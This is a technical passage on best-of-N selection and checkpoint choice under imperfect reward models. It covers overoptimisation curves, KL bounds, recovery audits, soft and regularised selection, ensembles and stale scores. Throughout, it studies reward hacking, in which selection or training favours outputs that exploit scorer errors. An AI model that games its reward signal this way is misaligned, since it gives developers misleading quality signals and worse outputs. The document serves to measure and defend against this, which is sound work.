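The two problems need different remedies. A developer can correct for the winner's curse by shrinking the winner's score or measuring the winner again. Neither step improves the choice when the scorer gives bad outputs higher scores, and shrinkage doesn't even change the candidates' order if their scores are equally reliable. To fix that problem, the developer has to lower N, change the selection rule or get a better scorer. Measuring the true quality of winners at two values of N, say 8 and 64, helps show which problem is present. If quality rises, the larger N is still improving the selection even if the gap between score and quality grows, but a fall in quality means the developer is overoptimising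 the scorer.

### Distance from the base model

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how far it moves outputs away from what the model would otherwise write. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and average over the selected outputs. At position u in the ranking, best-of-N makes outputs N u^(N−1) times as likely as a single draw does. The average logarithm of this factor is

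KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The distance is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 for N = 16, 5.91 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000, so it grows slowly with N.

The formula is exact if no two outputs share a score. In general it is an upper limit, a result Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues. For example, if a model can write only two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), however large N is.

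Limiting N guarantees that best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample, because an output can win only if it is in the pool. If the model writes a dangerous exploit once in a million attempts, then with N = 16 at most 16 in a million winners will contain it.

The divergence also limits how much average quality can change. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the gain can't exceed s√(2 KL). For N = 16, the divergence is 1.84 and the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, not far above the 1.77 that a perfect scorer would achieve. Reversing the sign of quality in the same argument gives the same limit for losses, so this divergence is compatible with both nearly the best possible improvement and a severe decline.

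Similarly, Wahi warns against measuring vulnerability by distance. A large change can be harmless if the scorer stays accurate along the way, and a small one can concentrate on an exploit that the base model already produces fairly often. If 1% of the base model's outputs are exploits, a pool of 64 contains at least one 47% of the time, although the divergence is only 3.2.

Divergences also can't be compared directly across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-N, both to improve quality and to overoptimise.

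### The 2022 curve and its successor

Measuring how true quality changes with N takes a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treating its scores as true quality. They used the gold model to compare pairs of answers written by a GPT-3 model, then trained smaller proxy reward models on these comparisons. They selected answers with the proxies and scored the winners with the gold model.

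With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score under best-of-N followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation works against it. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

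The peak is where the slope α − 2βd is zero, so d = α/(2β), and the gain there is α²/(4β). The corresponding number of candidates N satisfies ln N − (N − 1)/N = d². If the peak is at d = 2, for example, the best N is 147, but N = 16 gives 90% of the peak gain and N = 1,000 gives 95%. If the curve has roughly this shape, a developer doesn't need to find the best N very precisely, and erring low takes much less compute than erring high.

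Larger proxy models gave higher peak gold scores. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. With a 6-billion-parameter model writing the answers instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, selection improved the answers less, but gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The coefficients come from GPT-3-era models and are not suitable for reuse. The design also does not account for errors in the gold model, which stands in for human judgement and can be wrong about what people want.

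Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues looked for such a rule using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any N they tried.

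This peak gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(ln M) when the preference labels were noisy. The evidence is strong that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker on the exact formula.

In their theory, the gain can't exceed

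s√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL divergence passes the logarithm of the data, a stronger search can't extract any more from the comparisons. More data therefore justifies a larger N, but it raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times as many, would raise it by about 37% if every possible answer were relevant to the prompt, and by about 84% if only 1% were. The theory doesn't translate directly into a value for N, because p is unknown and the upper and lower limits depend on the data in slightly different ways.

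### Average quality and win rate

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how close best-of-N can come to a better way of answering the same prompt. Their answer depends on the scorer's error and on coverage, which measures how readily the base model produces the answers that the better method would give. If C is the coverage coefficient, a large C means that the base model rarely writes them. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers, and put quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and provided N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall in average quality is at most

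C/N + ε√N.

C/N is the loss from a pool that lacks good answers, and it shrinks as N grows. ε√N is the loss from the scorer's errors, and it grows with N because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely. This can multiply the mean squared error by N and the typical error by √N.

For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at N = 159, where it is 0.19. A scorer with a tenth of the error would raise the best N to 737 and cut the shortfall to 0.04, a 4.6-fold improvement. Huang and colleagues proved that a more cautious selection rule can achieve the full tenfold improvement. They also constructed cases in which best-of-N does this badly, so its weakness is not just an artefact of a loose bound.

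A larger N helps a developer find rare good answers but increases exposure to the scorer's errors. In the paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of several models rose and then fell as N increased.

These are worst-case results, and a year later one of the same researchers co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-N, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block note that in the earlier experiments, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the cautious rule or needed fewer samples. They also measure success by win rate instead of average quality. Win rate is how often the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting half. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to constant factors.

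The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and concern different quantities. Huang and colleagues assume that scores are close to true quality. Sriraman and Block assume only that the scorer usually gives the better of two answers the higher score. A scorer can satisfy their assumption and still make a few very serious mistakes, and they show that the assumption therefore guarantees nothing about average quality.

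Best-of-N needs fewer candidates to reach a high win rate than to reach a high average quality. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is brilliant and worth far more than all the others. To get a high average quality, a system has to find such answers, which takes about 1,000 candidates. A pool that large is also likely to include scorer errors that affect only one answer in 1,000. With a perfect scorer, 19 candidates are enough for a 95% win rate, and finding the brilliant answer could add at most five percentage points. A system aiming for a high win rate can therefore use a smaller pool, where rare scorer errors are less likely to appear.

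The choice between win rate and average quality depends on what the outputs are for. Win rate suits a chatbot whose developers mainly want users to prefer its replies. Average quality is better if one disastrous output can outweigh many small improvements, as with code that will run unattended. For tasks where answers are either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal for both.

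Tuning N still matters, because Sriraman and Block find that too large an N lowers the win rate as well. The figures in the table of glitches and exploits, which are exactly or very nearly win rates, also collapse when N is too large.

### Finding the best N

A few hundred outputs with both a score and a measurement of true quality can give an early warning that drawing more samples may do harm. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a softer kind of selection, in which higher-scoring answers are more likely to win but not certain to. Gentle selection helps if higher-scoring answers tend to have smaller losses, a measure of how bad an answer is. Stronger selection can backfire if losses also tend to be larger where scores are far from their average. In that case, there can be a best number of samples, and drawing more than that makes the results worse.

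In a solvable model, the best number of candidates is finite when the judge's standard for a good answer differs from the true one. The same pattern appeared qualitatively in a test where Llama-3-8B answered GSM8K problems and Mistral-7B judged the answers. Because the condition comes from an approximation for gentle selection, it is more useful as a warning sign than as a way to set N for strict best-of-N.

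Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a way to calculate the best N. They call the point after which true quality falls while the score keeps rising the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of outputs with known scores and true quality, replaces each score with its position u in the ranking, and finds the N at which

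∫ q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

The expression multiplying q(u) is the rate at which the winner's chance of being at position u changes as N grows. For N = 16, it is positive above the 94th percentile and negative below it. At the threshold value of N, the quality gained from outputs above the point where the sign changes equals the quality lost from those below it. In the example with 1% exploits, the equation gives N = 9.5, which matches the direct calculation.

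As the number of candidates grows, true quality can rise and then fall, but Khalaf and colleagues also describe cases where it rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises. In their experiments, small proxy reward models learned from a larger one, some of them from data in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Some proxies conflicted with the larger model from the start, and for those it was best not to select at all.

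They state a theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of true quality, but this is too broad. If the example with 1% exploits also includes a 0.1% share of outputs that are truly excellent and outscore even the exploits, expected quality peaks at 0.82 with about 10 candidates, falls to 0.28 with about 240, and climbs back to 0.86 with 2,000. The theorem holds if average true quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. Otherwise, the equation can have several solutions, and the developer has to compare the quality at each of them and at the largest feasible N.

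It is often simpler to estimate the whole curve. Suppose a developer has m outputs for one prompt, with their scores and true quality, and sorts them by score from lowest to highest. In a random subset of N, the output at rank i is the winner with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each output's true quality by this probability and adding up gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's expected quality, and repeating the sum for other values of N takes no new outputs. Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues averaged over subsets in this way.

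The hard part is measuring true quality near the top of the ranking. With 1,000 measured outputs, the estimate for N = 100 depends mostly on the 20 highest-scoring ones. If outputs are easy to score but their true quality is hard to measure, it makes sense to score many outputs, measure all of those near the top and a sample of the rest, and give each sampled output more weight to compensate for those left unmeasured.

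Choosing the N with the highest estimate is itself a selection by noisy score, so the quality measured at the peak will be somewhat too high. The curve is also an average, and on some prompts harm can begin at a much smaller N. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know where this happens for an individual prompt. Both are reasons to choose an N somewhat below the estimated peak. If the curve is as flat there as the one Gao and colleagues measured, the smaller N reduces quality only slightly and saves computation. It also leaves some margin if the model or scorer changes, although the developer should measure the curve again after a significant change to either.

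## Choosing a selection rule and testing the scorer on the actual choice

Best-of-N works only if the scorer reliably ranks better answers to the same prompt above worse ones. Developers often check instead how well scores correlate with reference scores across a whole dataset. A judge can pass that check by giving every answer to a hard prompt a low score and every answer to an easy prompt a high one, which doesn't help choose between answers to one prompt. So the first step is to test how well the scorer ranks answers to the same prompt. Taking the highest score is hard to beat if the scorer does this well. Other selection rules can limit the harm from poor rankings, but they can't add information that the scores lack.

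### Ranking answers to the same prompt

Landesberg ran this test on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. To see how well GPT-5 ranked answers to the same prompt, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores.

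Recovery measures what this means for selection. It is the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the scorer achieves:

recovery = (quality of chosen answers − quality of random answers) / (quality of best answers − quality of random answers).

Each quality is an average over all prompts. Recovery is 100% if the scorer always picks the best answer, 0% if it only matches a random pick, and negative if it does worse. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

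An invented example with two prompts shows the calculation. Each cell gives an answer's true quality, with its score in brackets.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Random | Best | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 (80) | 0.5 (80) | 0.4 (70) | 0.2 (60) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 (40) | 0.2 (50) | 0.2 (40) | 0.1 (30) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | | | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

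Two answers to prompt A tie for the top score, so the chosen quality is their average, 0.7. Recovery is (0.45 − 0.35)/(0.60 − 0.35), or 40%, even though the overall correlation between score and quality is 0.80. Averaging quality across prompts before dividing gives more weight to prompts where the choice matters more. Averaging the two prompts' separate recoveries, 50% and 0%, would give 25%.

Ties caused much of the loss in Landesberg's test. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal scores. Recalibrating the scores with an order-preserving transformation doesn't fix this, because the ties and the ranking stay the same. Across five judges, such a recalibration improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery (−0.3 points).

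The answers in the audit should resemble those the system will choose among. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at separating the other four. A small trial came closer to ordinary best-of-N by sampling all four answers from one model. GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%, a very uncertain figure because the trial had 24 prompts. An audit doesn't need thousands of prompts. Using reference scores for a random 500 of the 5,000 prompts, Landesberg estimated recovery at 23.2%, with a 95% interval of 17.3% to 29.1%.

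Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes useful when the within-prompt correlation reaches about 0.4, which corresponded to a recovery of nearly half in the main dataset. This is only a rough guide, since two other datasets had correlations of about 0.62 and 0.63 but recoveries of 49.5% and 86.7%, partly because one offered two answers per prompt and the other four. It is safer to measure recovery directly, at the N the system will use.

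### Comparing answers in pairs

Asking the judge which of two answers is better forces it to separate answers that would otherwise get the same score. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes the figures look better.

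The advantage disappeared when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers and choose the overall winner. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3%, compared with 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6%, compared with 79.8%. The pairwise method also used more than twice as many tokens with both models. Both samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that neither figure should be treated as typical. Pairwise judging is worth trying when ties are common, but it needs its own audit at the intended N.

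### Checking the top of the ranking

A scorer that chooses well among four answers can still fail among 64, because a larger pool depends more on the very highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, test whether a larger N does harm and, if so, where the harm begins. Their method needs a pool of answers with known quality for each prompt, and works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into two halves.
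2. On the first half, take the top-scoring eighth of the answers to each prompt and subtract the average quality of all answers from theirs. The result is called the tail excess.
3. If the tail excess is negative, find the N that gives the highest quality on the first half and use it as a cap. Otherwise, leave N alone.
4. Measure the effect of the cap on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

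They applied this to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. For the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the best N was 2, and correctness was 5.9 points lower at N = 32. Three other reward models lowered correctness as soon as N exceeded 1. Even the largest of these, Nemotron-340B, lowered it by 7.6 points at N = 32.

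Capping N raised correctness by 9.2 points on average in those six combinations. The average gain over all 65 was 0.85 points, almost exactly what the six alone would contribute. For the other 59, plain best-of-N with all 32 answers was fine.

Rank accuracy, which is how often a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, is a simpler measure than tail excess and identified the risky cases almost as well. When comparing a random case where the cap clearly helped with a random case where it didn't, tail excess ordered the two correctly 98.3% of the time and rank accuracy 97.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The shape of the score distribution, which can be measured without quality labels, did not help identify the risky cases.

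A positive tail excess doesn't prove that a large N is safe. In the earlier example with 1% worthless exploits, the top-scoring eighth has an average quality of 0.87, compared with 0.50 overall, but raising N from 10 to 32 lowers the winner's expected quality from 0.82 to 0.70. It makes sense to also use the test's labelled answers to estimate quality at every N, which would reveal the decline.

The test also can't measure how well the scorer chooses when N is larger than the pool. If a scorer goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of answers, those errors can affect at most 3% of choices at N = 32 but up to 63% at N = 1,000.

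Changing how the scorer receives its input can also change the best N. Gui and colleagues had a Tulu reward model score the same 256 answers to each of 500 math problems in two formats. The best N was 64 when the model received the question and answer, but only 4 when it received the answer alone. With only the answer, correctness fell by 6 points by N = 256. Hiding the question without changing the chat format caused no clear decline, so the format probably mattered as well as the missing question. A team that changes its scoring template should therefore repeat the test, even if it keeps the same reward model.

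### Soft best-of-N

A cap limits the influence of extreme scores by making the pool smaller. Soft best-of-N keeps the whole pool and makes the choice partly random. It picks candidate i, with score sᵢ, with probability

e^(βsᵢ) / (e^(βs₁) + … + e^(βs_N)).

The setting β is called the inverse temperature. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the rule approaches plain best-of-N. Candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 are chosen with probabilities of 44%, 36% and 20% at β = 2, and 72%, 27% and 1% at β = 10.

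The right β depends on the scale of the scores, so *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) first converts each score to its rank, scaled from 0 to 1. The rule can then make an answer at most e^β times as likely as it is in a single sample, however large N is.

In the exploit example, expected quality under soft selection with β = 10 settles at 0.81 as N grows, whereas under plain best-of-N it falls to zero. With β = 100, soft selection settles at only 0.36 because it is too close to taking the maximum. The best β, about 10.6, does no better than plain best-of-N with 10 candidates, which reaches 0.82. Soft selection here means tuning β instead of N, but a large N is no longer dangerous once β is right.

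Aminian and colleagues tested the rule on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, using a small Olmo model and up to 256 samples. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-N chose more harmful replies at large N, and soft selection lessened that increase. The effect was small, as harmlessness scores ranged only from about 0.48 to 0.52 with the weak model, compared with about 0.50 to 0.85 with a strong one. In their theory, the plain maximum is better when the scorer makes no errors, because random choice can then only pass over better candidates.

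Gui and colleagues compared their cap with a soft rule based on ranks. On the six risky combinations, the soft rule gained 9.2 points, as much as the cap. Over all 65 combinations, it gained 0.68 points, compared with 0.85 for the cap. This implies that the soft rule lost about 0.2 points on average on the other 59, where there was no problem to fix, though the overall difference between the two rules could be due to chance. A team with enough labelled answers to tune the soft rule's β can probably do as well by setting N instead.

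### Penalising unusual answers

Reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those they learned from, so another approach is to subtract a penalty for being unusual and then take the maximum as before. In regularised best-of-N, the winner is the candidate with the highest value of

score − β × distance from the model's typical answers.

Here β is the weight of the penalty. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to measure distance. One uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer, which penalises improbable wording. Another represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers (an embedding) and averages its distance from all N candidates, so an answer unlike the others needs a higher score to win. Because this method compares every pair, the computation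 grows with the square of N. The paper also tests a length rule that subtracts β divided by the number of tokens, which mainly penalises very short answers.

The experiments covered three datasets. A Mistral model generated 128 answers per prompt, five reward models were each used to select among them, and a sixth served as the measure of true quality. The weight β was tuned on 1,000 separate prompts for each dataset. In 13 of the 15 combinations of reward model and dataset, the embedding rule's win rate against plain best-of-N was between 49.0% and 52.5%, so it made almost no difference. The length rule's win rate ranged from 49.9% to 54.8%. The probability rule's win rate never exceeded 50% and fell as low as 13.9%, even though tuning always chose the smallest weight available.

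The embedding rule did much better in the other two combinations, winning 62.2% and 57.1% of comparisons. Both used a harmlessness dataset and weak reward models, whose scores had rank correlations of only 0.09 and 0.14 with the measure of true quality. With the weaker model, even a random answer beat the best-of-N choice 52.7% of the time. The penalty helped there mainly by reducing the influence of a bad scorer, and an audit of recovery would have shown that the scorer needed replacing.

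Ichihara and colleagues also tested a partly random version of the probability rule. This version has a theoretical guarantee of the best possible worst-case result if the scorer's errors stay within a certain set. It lost to plain best-of-N in every combination, winning 1.4% to 42.3% of comparisons. They suggest that the real errors may have been larger than the guarantee allows.

### Penalising answers the reward model finds unfamiliar

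An answer can be unusual without being hard to score, so Yu and colleagues base the penalty on how the reward model processes the answer. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. They treat a large prediction error on a candidate as a sign that the answer is unfamiliar. They put the errors and scores on the same scale, subtract a multiple of the error from the score, and choose the candidate with the highest result. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the score.

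The second network was trained on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, with up to 512 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Plain best-of-N | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
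| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

At N = 512 on GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 points. Using the best N without the penalty would have gained 7.8 of those points and saved most of the computation. The penalty still helps, since it beat even a well-tuned N by 3.3 points, but much of its benefit at N = 512 comes from offsetting the harm from too large an N.

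On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The scorer was apparently making the choice worse. A recovery audit would also have shown this. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In the paper's example, the reward model gave a higher score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it. Accuracy on the harder benchmarks was below 25% for every rule, so it is unclear how far these results apply to stronger models.

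The penalty's weight needs only rough tuning. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 80.2% when the penalty made up 60% of the combined score and 81.0% when it made up 80%, but only 76.0% at 40%. The second network's prediction target matters more. When Yu and colleagues had it predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

### Ensembles of reward models

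Before these methods, the most common proposal was to score each answer with several reward models and trust it less when the scores differed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Only the last needs tuning, and λ = 0.5 worked best. A larger reward model supplied both the training preferences and the measure of true quality.

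With up to 12,500 answers per prompt and a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, the ensembles' final quality scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single models. Quality eventually fell when the ensembles used the mean, but not when they used either of the other two rules. With correct labels, the improvement was about 30%, and none of the three rules overoptimised.

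In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion about ensembles than an earlier preprint of Coste and colleagues' paper. They found that the models in an ensemble need to differ from the start of their training. On a summarisation task with 64 candidates, a single reward model's choice beat the base model's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models that shared their initial training raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five trained separately from scratch raised it to 90.0%. Taking the mean score usually worked as well as more cautious rules, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

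Training on preferences determines only the difference between two answers' rewards, so each reward model may add its own constant to every answer's score for a given prompt. The minimum score across models is then meaningless, because it may come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training objective to keep rewards centred near zero. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt serves the same purpose when the models are already trained.

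Even separately trained reward models can make the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against an ensemble, about half of its replies became lists, compared with only about 8% of the replies in the preference data. All the reward models can extend a pattern in the same wrong direction when scoring unfamiliar answers, so their scores agree and don't reveal the error. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), for example, describes methods that share most of the weights between reward models or average several models into one. Sharing more weights may also leave less room for disagreement. The paper also notes that a single reward model can retain systematic biases even after training to make it more robust.

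### What these rules do with stale scores

These experiments tested unreliable scorers and unfamiliar answers but not stored scores of different ages, so any claim about how the rules handle old scores is an inference.

A uniform shift in the scorer doesn't affect the choice if all the scores are equally old. It doesn't change the probabilities in soft selection either, because adding a constant to every score cancels out. Scores of different ages are harder to handle. In the earlier example of four programs, A had an old score of 77.5 from a more lenient judge, while B, C and D had current scores of 75, 72 and 73. The true qualities of A, B, C and D were 70, 74, 68 and 71.

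| Rule | Chance of choosing A | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 70.0 |
| Random choice | 25% | 70.8 |
| Soft selection, β = 0.2 per point | 43% | 70.9 |
| Highest score of two random candidates | 50% | 71.5 |
| Subtract 3 points from the old score | 0% | 74.0 |

Soft selection and a smaller pool reduce the harm from the old score, but they also make the current scores count for less. Only the last rule, the deduction, uses the score's age. Any deduction above 2.5 points would lead to the right choice here, and measuring the judge's actual shift of 4.5 points would justify such a deduction.

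A penalty for uncertainty helps with stale scores only if it grows with the score's age or with the answer's distance from the scorer's training data. But an age penalty increases the error if the old judge was stricter than the new one, because the old scores are already too low. When the direction of the change is unknown, the shrinkage described earlier estimates expected quality better, because it doesn't always lower old scores. A penalty makes more sense when choosing a bad candidate would do much more harm than missing a good one.

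The unfamiliarity penalty addresses a different kind of staleness, in which the reward model is unchanged but the answers have moved away from its training data. It does not correct a month-old score for an ordinary answer. The penalty also depends on which answers the second network was trained on. Yu and colleagues used samples from the current model as a substitute for the reward model's training data. If a team updated the second network each time its language model changed, the penalty on new kinds of answers would shrink, even though the reward model would be no better at scoring them. To detect this kind of drift, the team should train the second network on the reward model's original data and keep it fixed. The penalty will then also lower the scores of answers that are new because they are better, so the team should check its weight against fresh measurements of quality.

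An ensemble has a similar weakness, because reward models trained on the same old preferences go out of date together and their scores may still agree.

The recovery audit can detect harm from stale scores if it uses the scores as the system will. If the live system compares month-old scores with new ones, the audit should do the same, with current measurements of true quality as the reference. Rescoring everything first would remove the stale scores that affect the system's choice. Comparing recovery before and after rescoring would show how much of the loss is due to the scores' age.

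## Choosing a checkpoint when the reward model has fallen behind

When training moves a language model away from the kind of replies its reward model was trained on, the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score can come much later in training than the best checkpoint. A developer can still use the reward-model score to narrow the choice, but should make the final selection with a scorer that wasn't used in training. That second scorer is noisy too, so small score differences between neighbouring checkpoints are weak evidence that one is better.

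### How an unchanged reward model goes out of date

Suppose a reply's quality depends only on its length x, in hundreds of words, and equals 4x − x², so the best reply has 200 words. Suppose also that the reward model can only fit a straight line. If developers fit it to replies whose lengths are spread symmetrically around an average of m hundred words, the line's slope will be 4 − 2m.

The reward model is a line fitted to the starting model's replies, which average 100 words, so its slope is 2 per 100 words and it gives higher reward to longer replies. Longer replies are better at first, but training against this line keeps lengthening them, and by 300 words they are no better than they were at 100, although their reward has risen by 4. A line fitted to 200-word replies would have been flat, and one fitted to 300-word replies would have given higher reward to shorter ones. Labelling more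 of the starting model's replies wouldn't help, because a slope of 2 is already the best fit to them.

Ackermann and colleagues make this argument in general form. With unlimited data, training finds the reward model that best predicts preferences between the starting model's replies, but improving the current model requires the one that best predicts preferences between the current model's replies. If no reward model of the chosen type matches human preferences exactly, these two reward models generally differ as soon as training has changed the model. The estimate is then statistically inconsistent, meaning that more data doesn't bring it to the right value. A reward model that matched human preferences everywhere would not have this problem, but real ones are imperfect and also have limited data.

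The gap between reward and quality doesn't always widen. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen model using a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct as the reward, and checked all 25,600 samples in each run against an answer key. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, and the gap stayed flat throughout training. Few developers have an answer key for everything, but they can measure the gap on a sample of replies at each checkpoint. If the reward model and an independent scorer use different scales, developers can compare pairs of replies from the current model and count how often both scorers give the same reply the higher score. Falling agreement is a sign that the reward model is falling behind.

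### Five checkpoints and two scores

In this invented example, a developer saves five checkpoints and tests each on the same 500 questions without using the reward model to grade the answers.

| Training step | Reward-model score | Independent accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8 | 61% | ±4.3 points |
| 400 | 1.3 | 66% | ±4.2 points |
| 600 | 1.7 | 68% | ±4.1 points |
| 800 | 2.0 | 65% | ±4.2 points |
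| 1,000 | 2.2 | 58% | ±4.3 points |

The reward model scores step 1,000 highest, but that checkpoint's independent accuracy is 10 points below step 600's and lower even than step 200's. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in best-of-N as the pool grew, whereas here it occurs over training steps.

Step 600 has the highest independent score, but it leads step 400 by only 2 points. Treating the two scores as separate measurements gives that difference a margin of ±5.8 points. Because both checkpoints answered the same 500 questions, the developer can instead count the questions that only one of them got right. If step 600 alone was right on 35 and step 400 alone on 25, the margin shrinks to ±3.0 points, which is still too wide to show which checkpoint is better. If the counts for steps 600 and 1,000 were 75 and 25, step 600 would lead by 10 points with a margin of ±3.8, so step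 1,000 would be clearly worse.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest independent score also brings back the winner's curse. If steps 400, 600 and 800 were equally good and any two of them disagreed on 12% of questions, the highest of their three scores on 500 questions would be about 0.9 points too high on average. On 36 questions, it would be about 3.5 points too high.

### Evidence on picking the peak

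In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes choosing checkpoints of a small search agent with about 36 questions per dataset. On those questions, the chosen checkpoint scored 66.7% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighbouring checkpoints swapped ranks, though the best training method stayed the best.

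These tests compared answers with known answers, so an outdated reward model can't explain the fall. Selection probably explains some of it, but perhaps not all. Two evaluations of the same agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1% overall, and Verma has not established why they differ. How an evaluation is run can evidently matter as much as the number of questions.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) ran a more controlled test in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward model. For each of 75 training runs, they split the evaluation questions in half and picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. That checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half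 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34). Nearly all of the apparent gain came from choosing and measuring the checkpoint on the same questions.

In 60 mathematics runs, raising the number of validation questions from 32 to about 310 improved the chosen checkpoints' scores on separate test questions by 0.32 points. Those checkpoints were still only 0.01 points better than the final checkpoint, with an interval of −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, a common rule, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last one. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with common-sense questions. They fixed the method before training and the checkpoint choices before testing, and again found no clear gain over the final checkpoint.

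For supervised fine-tuning of this kind, the final checkpoint is therefore a good default and the baseline that other selection rules have to beat. It isn't a safe default when training against an outdated reward model, because the last checkpoint may be the most damaged. In both settings, a selection rule can beat another rule and still do no better than a fixed choice.

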